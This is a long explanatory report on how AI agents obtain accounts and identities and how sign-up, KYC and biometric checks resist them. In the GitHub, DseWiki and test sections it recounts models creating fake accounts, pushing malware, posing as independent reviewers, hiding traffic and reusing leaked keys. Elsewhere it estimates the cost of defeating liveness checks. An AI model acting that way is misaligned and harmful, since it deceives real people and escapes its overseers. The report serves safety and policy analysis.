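If four email providers require an American phone number, which costs 26 cents, and a fifth requires nothing, an email address is still free. Blocking addresses from the fifth provider raises the price to 26 cents, until another provider without checks opens.

If an email provider asks for a phone number but accepts one from any country, an 8-cent number is enough to pass the check, whatever a number costs in Japan. The true cost of an account is the total cost of the cheapest route to it. A strict check raises that cost only if every cheap route includes it.

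Websites can close the gap in two ways, but both burden honest users. They can accept only a short list of strict email providers, which shuts out people who run their own mail or use a small service. Or they can ask for a phone number or card themselves. This is natural for a bank, but a free registry that depends on volunteers might lose many of them, and it would have to store personal details it doesn't collect now.

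### Invented colleagues on GitHub

A week after the PyPI incident, another test of Mythos 5 went wrong, and this time the model got its accounts with much less trouble. *Incident Report*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

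In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, for software that it thought its target used. It picked a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. GitHub's sign-up checks did not stop the model from opening an account, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The model then proposed a change containing malicious code.

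It then tried to get the change accepted by writing to the project's two maintainers under made-up names. A member of the public tried the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The model used a second account to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, shows that the model planned to delay this message by a few minutes so that it would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". A human maintainer refused the change. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that GitHub later suspended the account the model had created.

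This was a very small Sybil attack. The second account was useful only because readers would take it for a second person. Nothing GitHub required at sign-up established whether it was one, though a uniqueness check might have. The maintainer did not need to know who wrote the code, because a careful reader could see that it was malicious. That defence works for software changes, which reviewers can inspect, but it would help less with product reviews or petition signatures, which are valuable mostly because each comes from a separate person.

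AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The model had hidden the origin of its traffic to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The activity ended because of an alert at AISI, not at GitHub, after AISI's security team noticed the disguised traffic leaving its own systems. An agent running on a rented server would have no such team monitoring its traffic.

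The agent also left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, including instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. Sharing accounts lowers the cost of an identity. If ten agents share an account that cost $200 to obtain, the cost is $20 per agent, and nine of them never faced the check. Websites can look for accounts that suddenly behave differently, but most checks happen only once, at sign-up.

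### Sites that ask for nothing

Some agents avoided sign-up forms altogether. In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a mostly dormant German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that the site is open to community edits, like Wikipedia, and that the agents used it for about two months. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits. Independent researchers discovered this in late August while searching the web for traces of unauthorised agents.

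According to Willison's timeline, the agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. In response to someone deleting pages in alphabetical order, they began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, and resumed briefly at the start of July.

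Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports similar cases elsewhere, involving agents that seem to have been OpenAI's. They made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. They also found access keys that other people had left exposed online, and used them to download public crime figures from an FBI website. Almost anyone could have got a key by asking, but the agents skipped even that light check by using one that somebody else had registered.

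These cases bear on the claim that an AI needs more than the routes that have no checks. Those routes were enough for sending messages and storing notes, and the DseWiki moderator could not keep up with the volume. A public wiki cannot hold money or sign a lease, however, and the agents' pages lasted only as long as nobody deleted them. An AI could use such sites to coordinate many copies of itself, but it would still need an account somewhere to be paid or to rent a computer.

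### Planned tests

Evaluators have also tested these abilities deliberately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) tested five models on *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families from the AI Security Institute. It breaks self-replication into four parts: getting resources, copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the families, and on nine when given only the hardest versions. Models could already rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

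Allowing ten attempts raises RepliBench's scores considerably. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts has only about a 7% chance on each one. It would need about 15 attempts per success on average, and a real company would see the 14 failures. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether a model can ever do a task than of how hard it would be to do it repeatedly. Later that year, the institute reported success rates above 60% on similar tasks, which suggests that models improved quickly.

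In a newer test, run before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute looked at what the model chose to do in simulated versions of the kind of exercise that had gone wrong in July, again without cyber classifiers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and that these included creating fake identities. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so the test shows that GPT-6 Astra would try to create fake identities, but not whether a real website would accept them.

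### What the accidents can show

Planned tests have a known number of attempts, but they have to use imitations because evaluators can hardly let a model defraud a real bank. In the accidental cases, the number of attempts is unknown, but the CAPTCHAs, email providers and maintainers were real, and the providers and maintainers didn't know that a test was going on. One success is enough to show that a current model can open a registry account with no human help and no money, but it does not give a pass rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with it (21%), but that is how often it strayed from the test, not how often it passed a check when it tried. The runs were also not independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

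The evidence of what the agents can do holds despite the missing safeguards, because turning off a classifier did not make PyPI's CAPTCHA any easier or supply a phone number. The evidence about how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use is much weaker. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its general-release model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, including the one at PyPI. But these classifiers look for cyberattacks, so they would have little to detect if an agent opened an email account to sell shoes.

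It is also unclear what the model thought it was doing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. Anthropic later replayed the run and questioned the model at an early point, and it said it would stop if it met identity verification that looked genuine. In another replay, researchers added a line stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, and the model then never uploaded the package by its original route. If a model held back at real checks, its results would understate its ability.

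There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this explanation, though. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in simulated repeats of the AISI test the model gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were not real. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. In Anthropic's own simulated repeat of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more inclined to do this than its predecessors, so the trend is not consistent across companies.

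The known cases are also a biased sample, because they are the ones somebody noticed. Anthropic found the PyPI incident only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The security company whose database the model entered had not reported anything. An agent that fails visibly or floods a wiki with edits is easier to find than one that opens a single account and uses it quietly.

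## Know-your-customer rules, government ID and in-person requirements

GitHub and PyPI can decide how carefully to check new users, but know-your-customer (KYC) rules give banks less choice. The main US rule for banks is *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, published in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

### Opening a bank account in the United States

When someone in the United States uses a phone to apply for a bank account, the bank must obtain their name, date of birth, address and an identification number before opening it. Americans give a taxpayer number, usually their Social Security number. Foreigners can instead give the number of a passport or another government document.

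The bank must then verify who the customer is. It can look at a document, such as an unexpired driving licence or passport. It can also use what the rule calls non-documentary methods, such as contacting her, comparing her details with a credit agency's records, or asking another bank for a reference. The bank may open the account without seeing any document or meeting her, as long as its written procedures cover those situations.

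A bank can also verify a customer within "a reasonable time" after opening the account, and until then it decides what the customer may do with the account. A bank that let new customers send large payments before verifying them would be exposed to users who, like Mythos 5, need an account for only minutes.

The bank's procedures must let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, though the rule doesn't define this as a percentage. The bank has to consider its size, its customers, the kinds of account it offers and how people open them. *Interagency interpretive guidance*, from FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial crime bureau) and the bank regulators, explains that the four pieces of information are a minimum, which banks should supplement with checks suited to the risk. The procedures must also cover when to refuse or close an account, and when to report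 the customer to the authorities, if the bank cannot form a reasonable belief.

A bank can therefore be deceived without breaking the rule. The law allows *p*, the chance in the earlier formula that a false application succeeds, to be above zero, and lets each bank decide how far to reduce it.

The rule is mainly about which human the customer is, one of the five properties that checks can test. It does not require the bank to check that a living person is at the other end of the connection, or that the customer has only one account. If a program typed in the Ohio woman's details, a comparison with a credit agency's records would succeed just as it would if she had typed them. The comparison shows that the details belong together, but not who entered them. Many banks also ask for a selfie for this reason, though people can attack that check too.

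An AI that applied in its own name would fail much sooner. Under *31 CFR 1020.100 definitions*, a customer is a natural or legal person who opens an account. If an individual opens an account for a child, or for something that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, that individual is the customer. A bank would probably also treat someone who opened an account for an AI as the customer. An owner could therefore open an account for an AI, but an AI without an owner would have nobody to list as the customer.

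### Finding the people behind a company

A company can hold an account in its own name, so banks have to look for the humans behind it. *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, from the FFIEC, the council of US bank regulators, explains that criminals can launder money through companies because a company can conceal its true owners.

Under eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, the bank must identify every individual who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or indirectly. It must also identify one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive. If five people each own a fifth of a company, none of them reaches the threshold, and the bank has to identify only the manager. For a nonprofit corporation, too, it has to identify only the manager. The rule exempts some customers entirely,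 including stock-exchange-listed companies and regulated insurers, which other authorities already supervise.

The bank gets these names from the person opening the account, who certifies, to the best of their knowledge, that the names are correct. It must then verify the identity of each person named, and may use photocopies of documents to do so. But it may take the customer's word that these people are the owners unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on this. The check is therefore better evidence that a named person exists than that they control the company. If an AI ran the company and named a real person as its manager, checking that person's passport would not reveal that the AI was in control.

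In February 2026 FinCEN announced an order reducing how often banks must identify the owners of companies that open accounts. Banks previously had to do this each time a company opened an account. Now they must do it when the company opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. This saves existing customers from filling in the same form repeatedly, but if control of a company passes to somebody else, the bank may rely on the old names until something prompts a new check.

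FinCEN argues that the change does not weaken the basic safeguards, since banks must still monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. It has since proposed wider changes to its customer due diligence rules. In *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot*, Díaz Santos (2026) sees these proposals as part of a move towards continuous checking. He wrote for a company that sells monitoring software, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. If he is right, the changes would mainly affect *q*, the share of false accounts that banks find and close each month.

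### The international standard and the European rules

The American rules follow an international standard from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Under its tenth recommendation, financial institutions should refuse anonymous accounts, identify each customer, and verify the customer's identity using reliable and independent documents or data. They should also identify the natural persons who ultimately own or control a company. The FATF sets these aims and leaves each country to write the detailed law.

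The European Union's rules will be stricter than the American ones in several ways. Its new anti-money-laundering regulation, published on EUR-Lex, applies from 10 July 2027 to banks, cryptocurrency firms and many other businesses in all member states. A new customer will have to give their place of birth and nationalities as well as the details an American bank requires. In ordinary cases, the bank must also see an identity document or use an approved form of electronic identification. Matching typed details against a database will not be enough on its own. A bank that cannot complete its checks must refuse the customer or end the relationship.

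For companies, the regulation also uses a 25% ownership threshold, but sets out how to calculate indirect ownership. Suppose a man owns 40% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the bank's customer, and he also owns 10% of the customer directly. His total share is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 30%, so the bank must identify him. It must separately look for anyone who controls the company by other means, and check what it has been told against official ownership registers. If it still finds no owner, it must record this and identify the senior managers instead.

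Two further duties could affect AI agents, though the legislators were presumably thinking of humans. A bank must repeat its checks if it doubts whether "the person they interact with" is the customer or someone with authority to act for the customer, so a bank that suspects a program is using an account would at least have a reason to contact the account holder. It must also identify anyone who claims to act on a customer's behalf. An authorised AI agent cannot give the required place of birth, and the regulation has no separate procedure for it.

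Both systems are based on the assumption that a search for a company's owners will eventually reach a human. If an AI controlled a company with no human owner, the only people the bank could record would be nominal managers who did not run it.

### Three levels of identity proofing

The bank rules leave a lot of room for judgement about what counts as good evidence. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are more specific. They set three levels of assurance for identity proofing, the process of linking an applicant to one real, recorded person. Federal agencies use the guidelines for online services, and many private companies also use them, but the bank rules do not require any particular level.

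NIST grades identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. For example, it classes a bank account, a phone account and a student card as fair, and a physical driving licence as strong. Superior evidence, such as a chip passport, a mobile driving licence or the EU's digital identity wallet, carries the issuer's digital signature. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out how much evidence an applicant needs and how the provider must link it to them.

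| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One piece of any grade, though fair evidence must have a portrait or allow a digital check | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Same as level 2 |
| Link to the applicant | A code, a login or a face comparison, for one piece | A code, a login or a face comparison, with stricter limits for stronger evidence | A face or other biometric comparison, plus a biometric sample that the provider keeps |
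| Remote proofing | Yes, with or without a human agent | Yes, with or without a human agent | No, the applicant must visit a controlled site |

Even level 1 requires more than the phone number that Mythos 5 failed to obtain. A phone account can serve as fair evidence, but the provider must also check the applicant's details, including a government identifier, against a reliable source. An AI could rent a number for a few cents and still have no official record matching its details.

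A bank account counts as evidence of identity because banks have to follow KYC rules. The bank may have relied on a driving licence, and another company may then rely on the bank. This chain has the same weakness as the one that links email addresses to phone numbers, because an error at one bank can help someone use a false identity elsewhere. NIST limits this risk at level 2 by never accepting a bank account without a stronger document.

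Level 2 does not require a face comparison either. A provider can instead post a code to the applicant's home address, after checking that address against an authoritative source. NIST considers this a reasonable deterrent to large-scale attacks, because letters are slow and need a delivery address. An AI making the 1,000 attempts in the earlier example would need access to 1,000 letters, sent to addresses linked to the applicants in official records. NIST acknowledges that relatives can intercept the post and that fraudsters can have it forwarded, so the method works better against large numbers of false applications than against one determined person.

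Only level 3 requires the applicant to go somewhere. A trained agent either sits in the same room or watches over high-resolution video while the applicant uses a kiosk that the provider controls. An agent in the room must check the source of any biometric sample for materials such as putty or glue, and confirm that the sample comes from the applicant. At a kiosk, scanners read the documents, and the remote agent must be able to see everything the applicant does. An AI cannot pass by controlling a camera feed, because the provider owns the camera, so it would need a human to make the visit. Agents learn to recognise signs of coercion and manipulation, but a person who helps the AI willingly might show none.

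### Where people still have to appear in person

Few everyday transactions require an in-person identity check. These checks are still required mostly where governments issue the documents that everyone else relies on. Adults applying for their first US passport must appear before an official, although many people can renew by mail or online. US government employees also go through attended identity proofing to get their identity cards, and NIST classes those cards as superior evidence of identity.

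American employers must examine documents showing that each new hire is who they claim to be and may work in the country. The employer or its representative traditionally had to do this with the employee physically present. Since August 2023, employers who use the government's E-Verify system have been able to examine copies and then speak to the employee over live video instead. This is convenient for remote workers, but a person's appearance is easier to fake on video than face to face.

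Neither the American rule nor the new European regulation requires an ordinary customer to visit a branch, though a bank can ask for a visit when it cannot verify someone remotely. A customer who verifies remotely with a passport may still have appeared in person to get it, perhaps nine years earlier, and that one appearance before an official can support dozens of later remote checks.

How documents are issued therefore matters more than any single bank's procedures. If an official wrongly issues a genuine passport, every institution that accepts it repeats the mistake. Even a correctly issued passport doesn't stop its holder from letting somebody else use the result of that one visit.

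### How a government can vouch for someone at a distance

A photograph of a passport is weak evidence because the bank can check only what is visible in the image. The chip inside the passport is harder to fake. It holds the printed details, a portrait, and a digital signature made with the issuing country's secret key. A phone can read the chip, and the bank can check the signature with the country's public key. Changing one letter of the name or one pixel of the portrait makes the signature invalid, so without the secret key a forger cannot create a new passport or alter an old one. Many chips also contain their own key, which cannot be read out, so a phone can detect a copied chip.

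The digital signature on a passport's chip makes its data almost impossible to forge, but it does not show who is holding the passport. A thief's phone can read a stolen passport's chip as easily as the owner's phone can. NIST therefore requires a separate step, such as comparing the applicant's face with the passport portrait. When the applicant is at home, checking that the face is genuine still depends on a camera.

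A mobile driving licence stores the signed details on a phone along with a secret key. The holder unlocks the licence with a PIN, a fingerprint or their face. The phone then uses the key, much as in Google's phone check, to prove that it is the device the issuer gave the licence to. The holder can also disclose one fact at a time, such as showing a bar that they are over 21 without revealing their address.

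The EU's digital identity wallet works on similar principles and is meant to operate across all member states, so a person could use it to identify themselves to a bank in another country. A 2024 law gave each member state until the end of 2026 to offer a wallet, and gave many private companies, including banks, about another year to accept it. Using one is voluntary. As of early December 2026, the launch deadline is weeks away, and banks cannot expect every customer to have a wallet.

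The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has been writing the detailed standards for checking customers. Its February 2026 draft, which appears in Springlex's *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026), required banks to use approved electronic identification for remote checks. A bank could use an identity document instead if electronic identification was unavailable or the bank could not reasonably expect the customer to provide it.

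According to *2026 AML CFT consultations*, a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer, a bank would have to justify using the fallback, but the draft did not make clear when electronic identification counted as unavailable. The EBF, the European banks' trade association, asked that banks be allowed to keep their existing remote checks until the new tools were fully deployed.

AMLA completed its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) in September, but the European Commission still has to adopt them. *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026) reports that the standards cover documents, electronic credentials and alternative ways to sign up online. As with PyPI's email providers, the easiest accepted route determines how hard it is to use a false identity. A bank gains little from an unforgeable wallet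 if an applicant can easily claim not to have one and send a picture of a passport instead.

The wallet could still help a bank allocate its effort. If 80% of honest applicants used it, the bank could spend five times as much on checking each of the others for the same total cost. But an AI could avoid those checks by getting a wallet holder to approve the transaction.

### Money and computers outside the rules

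Know-your-customer rules apply to particular kinds of firm. A self-held cryptocurrency wallet requires only a secret key, with no such firm to check the holder's identity. Regulators therefore concentrate on the companies that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or hold it for customers.

Under the European regulation, most businesses have to apply full checks to a one-off transaction only if it is worth €10,000 or more. A cryptocurrency firm must apply them from €1,000 and must verify the customer's identity even for smaller amounts. When money comes from or goes to a self-held wallet, the firm must also take steps to reduce the risk, such as identifying the wallet's owner, asking where the money came from or monitoring the transfers more closely. It does not have to identify the other party every time.

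Stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, would be especially useful to an AI because their price hardly moves. In June 2026, FinCEN and the US bank regulators proposed identification rules for the companies that issue them, in the Federal Register's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). Issuers would collect much the same information as banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, banking agencies propose customer ID requirements for stablecoin issuers* (2026). This would identify people who open accounts with an issuer, but a program that received the tokens from somebody else's wallet might not have to deal with the issuer.

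The EUR-Lex text also lets supervisors exempt electronic money products holding no more than €150 from some checks, but the conditions make these products of little use to an AI. The customer cannot reload the product, link it to a payment account, or exchange its value for cash or cryptocurrency, and the issuer must watch for suspicious transactions. Spending €10,000 this way would take 67 products, and the holder could spend the money only with the issuer or within its network of sellers. Payment firms in the EU will generally have to refuse anonymous prepaid cards from other countries.

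Most cloud computing companies have no know-your-customer duties because they rent out computers rather than handle money. They often ask for a payment card, but a provider that accepts cryptocurrency does not need one.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records such as their address, means of payment and IP addresses. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The rule would have exempted American customers, but a company would first have had to establish that a customer was American.

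The department took comments until April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The duty to report AI training rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The duty to identify customers rested on a separate order that Trump signed at the end of his first term, so the department could probably revive that part without starting again. Even if revived, the proposed rule would not cover foreign companies that don't resell American services, or anyone who buys a computer outright.

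### Living on the uncovered routes

An AI could do business to a limited extent without a bank account. For example, it could translate documents for customers who pay in stablecoins, then use those to rent a server from a small company that accepts them and to pay willing freelancers. Denton is right that cryptocurrency must eventually be converted into ordinary money for most purposes, but the server company and the freelancers can do this instead of the AI, passing the exchange's identity checks under their own names.

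Investigators could question these people. But each of them might have only a wallet address and messages from a correspondent, so finding them would not necessarily lead to the AI or stop it.

Income is a tighter limit, because most customers want to pay by card or bank transfer, and a seller who accepts these normally needs an account with a firm that has KYC duties. An AI outside the banking system can sell only to people who hold cryptocurrency and are willing to use it. The agent that Qu and colleagues mention earned about $200 in a week. If a processor powerful enough to run a capable model cost $2 an hour, running one all week would cost $336. An agent with that income could pay for a small server and occasional use of somebody else's model, but not for running its own model on such a processor continuously.

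If an AI's income grew to $20,000 a week, it could afford dozens of these processors and would have more reason to enter the system where identity is checked. It might want a long contract with a large cloud provider, employees on a payroll, or an office, and the other party would normally expect a bank account and a legally recognised customer. The routes that the rules don't cover are therefore enough for an AI with a steady income to survive at a small scale, but they are much less suitable for an ordinary business that deals with the public.

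This supports Denton's claim about scale for now, but his argument depends on cryptocurrency remaining inconvenient for most buyers and sellers. If shops, employers and cloud companies began to accept stablecoins from self-held wallets as readily as cards, an AI could do much more without dealing with a bank.

### People without papers

Stricter rules would also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents that are out of date or in a former name, or had to leave their documents behind when they fled their homes.

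Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 100 are false. A stricter document rule would stop 90 of the false ones but also turn away 1% of honest applicants, or 999 people. The bank might accept this for large business loans, but it would be hard to justify for a basic account that receives someone's wages.

The existing rules make some allowance for people who lack the usual documents or an address. Under the eCFR, an American applicant with no home or business address can give the address of a relative or another contact. Banks must also have procedures for people who have no photo ID, and may open accounts for those still waiting for a taxpayer number. AMLA's February draft, in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, would have let banks use "other credible means" to obtain the required information about homeless people and migrants who have no residence permit but cannot return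 home, because the regulation does not exempt either group from giving it.

Each exception could also give an AI a way in, but the risk is lower when the bank can find a person who stands in for the missing document. Under AMLA's draft, if a child has no passport, a parent or guardian would have to be identified instead, which does little to help an AI without an owner. A shelter worker who vouches for a homeless man in person provides a similar safeguard. Accepting a typed explanation instead of a document is riskier because it doesn't give the bank a person to find. It is also much cheaper, because a web form avoids the cost of shelter workers' visits and bank staff's time.

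## Synthetic identities made from forged documents, generated faces and invented people

A synthetic identity belongs to no actual person. Someone invents it outright or assembles it from real and false details, such as a child's Social Security number and a made-up name. American banks used to classify such cases in different ways, so the Federal Reserve convened 12 fraud experts in 2020 to agree on a definition, according to its *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined*. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Definition* (2021) gives their definition, which is combining pieces of personal information to invent a person or organisation for dishonest gain.

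The Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1* divides the crime into creating the identity and using it to commit fraud. An AI might do only the first. Banks often discover an invented customer when a loan goes unpaid. If an AI invented a person to rent servers and then paid its bills, the bank would have no loss to investigate.

A victim of identity theft may open a letter about a loan she never took out and call the bank. When the borrower is invented, there is no such victim to report the fraud. Fraudsters can also choose any face for an invented person, whereas a thief with a stolen passport may need to impersonate its owner with a deepfake, a picture, video or voice that AI has generated or altered to seem authentic.

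### Two ways to deceive the camera

When someone applies for an account on a phone, the software usually checks whether their identity document is genuine, compares its portrait with a selfie, and runs a liveness check, which tests whether the selfie comes from a living person present at the time. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active liveness checks, which ask the person to blink or move their head, from passive ones, which analyse an ordinary picture or video.

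In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask, a screen or a counterfeit card. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's signal with a ready-made video. A liveness check may detect the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen, but an injected video has neither, so the software has to find flaws in the video itself or verify that the signal came from a real camera on an unmodified phone.

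An AI cannot physically hold up a mask, so without human help it could attempt only an injection attack. Most public test results, however, concern presentation attacks. Remote attackers also have time to practise. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out that they work in private and can try again with little effort.

### What the government tests found

The best independent figures come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tests commercial products at a site in Maryland. Its 2025 programme, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, tested each stage of a remote check separately and set minimum standards for security and ease of use.

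| Stage | Products tested | Met the security standard | Accepted enough honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Face match | 16 | 7, against impostors of similar demographics | At least 10 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 8 |

The document stage tested products on more than 2,000 genuine IDs and thousands of fakes, according to *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, published by Microblink, one of the companies that took part. The best product accepted only 0.88% of the fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The others did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes one that rejected just 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes,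 and another that rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted over 10% of fakes.

Face matching went better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports a sample of 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that, on the median product, impostors who were demographically similar to the real cardholder caused 11 times as many errors as random ones. The error rate can still be very low. Shufti, one of the most successful companies, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts by similar impostors, or 0.02%.

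Face matching mainly stops people from using somebody else's ID card. It does little against an invented person, because whoever forges the document also chooses the portrait and can make it match the face in the video. An invented customer therefore has to get past only the document and liveness checks, where the products did worse.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers liveness detection results released in March 2026. The one passive product that met the security standard missed 1.7% of attacks and took 2.3 seconds. An active product missed 3.3%, rejected 4.8% of honest users and took 23 seconds. Another stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of honest users.

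In an earlier round of DHS tests, with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks, results varied even more. Four products stopped every attack, while one missed 88% of those that used screens and printouts, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Active checks also wrongly rejected 9% of honest people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says* presents such mixed results as a predictable stage in developing the technology. That may be fair to the industry, but DHS publishes the results under code names, so they don't show a bank which products did badly, and the companies that make those products have little reason to tell it.

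The products wrongly reject more people in ordinary conditions. In September 2024, Howard and colleagues had 634 volunteers take pictures on three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine passive products, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of honest users. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine kept wrongful rejections below 3% on every phone. When volunteers took selfies with an automatic app, only four did, and in dim light only one did. One product rejected almost nobody in office light but 66% of iPhone users in dim light. A bank needs another way to verify people who are wrongly rejected, and attackers can try to get through that check too.

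If the stages fail independently, an attacker's chance of passing all of them is the separate chances multiplied together. If a bank combined the document product that accepted 13.8% of fakes with the active liveness product that missed 3.3% of attacks, 0.46% of false applications would pass both. At $20 per attempt, as in the earlier example, an accepted identity would cost about $4,400 instead of $200. The bank would also turn away about 5.4% of honest applicants.

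That price holds only for attacks like the ones DHS tested. If an injected video passed the same liveness check half the time, an accepted identity would cost about $290. An AI would use injected videos, so the higher price may greatly overstate how well the bank could keep it out.

### Detectors and human reviewers

Software can also look for signs of a deepfake in the picture itself. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 face-swapped images and tested six open-source detectors. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real picture. Fewer than half the detectors scored above 60%, and the worst did no better than guessing, which would score 50%. The detectors had scored almost perfectly on older collections of fakes, which suggests they had learned the flaws of particular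 generators. Compressing or retouching the images could reduce performance considerably. Both researchers work for Sumsub, which sells identity checks and might benefit if free detectors look poor, but they published their code and data so others can check the results.

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) proposes comparing the face in the video with a picture of the customer that the bank already trusts. This could expose someone impersonating an existing customer, but the bank would have no trusted picture of an invented person who applies as a new customer.

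Banks can ask a person to check for generated faces, but people vary in how well they spot them. In Gray, Davis and colleagues' *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), untrained people with ordinary abilities caught about 31% of the fakes, while super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, caught 41%. A separate set of participants had about five minutes of training on flaws in generated faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that, after training, ordinary participants scored 51% and super-recognisers 64%.

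Two other studies found that people did little better than guessing. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 participants judged a set of difficult images correctly 54% of the time. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes an Australian study of 125 people, in which those with ordinary abilities did only slightly better than chance but were confident in their judgement. The best generated faces had no obvious flaws. If anything gave them away, it was that they were unusually symmetrical and average.

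Yet Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that 1,664 people averaged 85% accuracy when judging portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. The choice of pictures is probably one reason for the difference. The Australian researchers had screened out faces with obvious flaws, and Pavão had selected hard cases. Kim and Kim's collection also contained two generated portraits for every real one. If each participant saw that mixture, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%.

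A fraudster can discard any face that looks wrong, so the faces a bank's reviewer sees are closer to those in the difficult sets. But the reviewer also has a document and an application to examine.

### A million applications

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when most applicants are honest. Suppose a bank receives a million applications, of which 1%, or 10,000, are false. Its detector catches 95% of the false applications and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Then 500 false applications pass, and the bank flags 9,500 false applications and 9,900 honest ones. More than half of the flagged applications are honest, even though the detector classified almost 99% of all applications correctly.

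The proportion depends heavily on how common fraud is. If only one application in a thousand were false, the same detector would flag 950 false applicants and 9,990 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. A 1% error rate may also be optimistic. For a typical product, Howard and colleagues' model predicts that 2.8% of honest people would fail when taking their own selfies. In the main example, that rate would put 27,720 honest people under suspicion.

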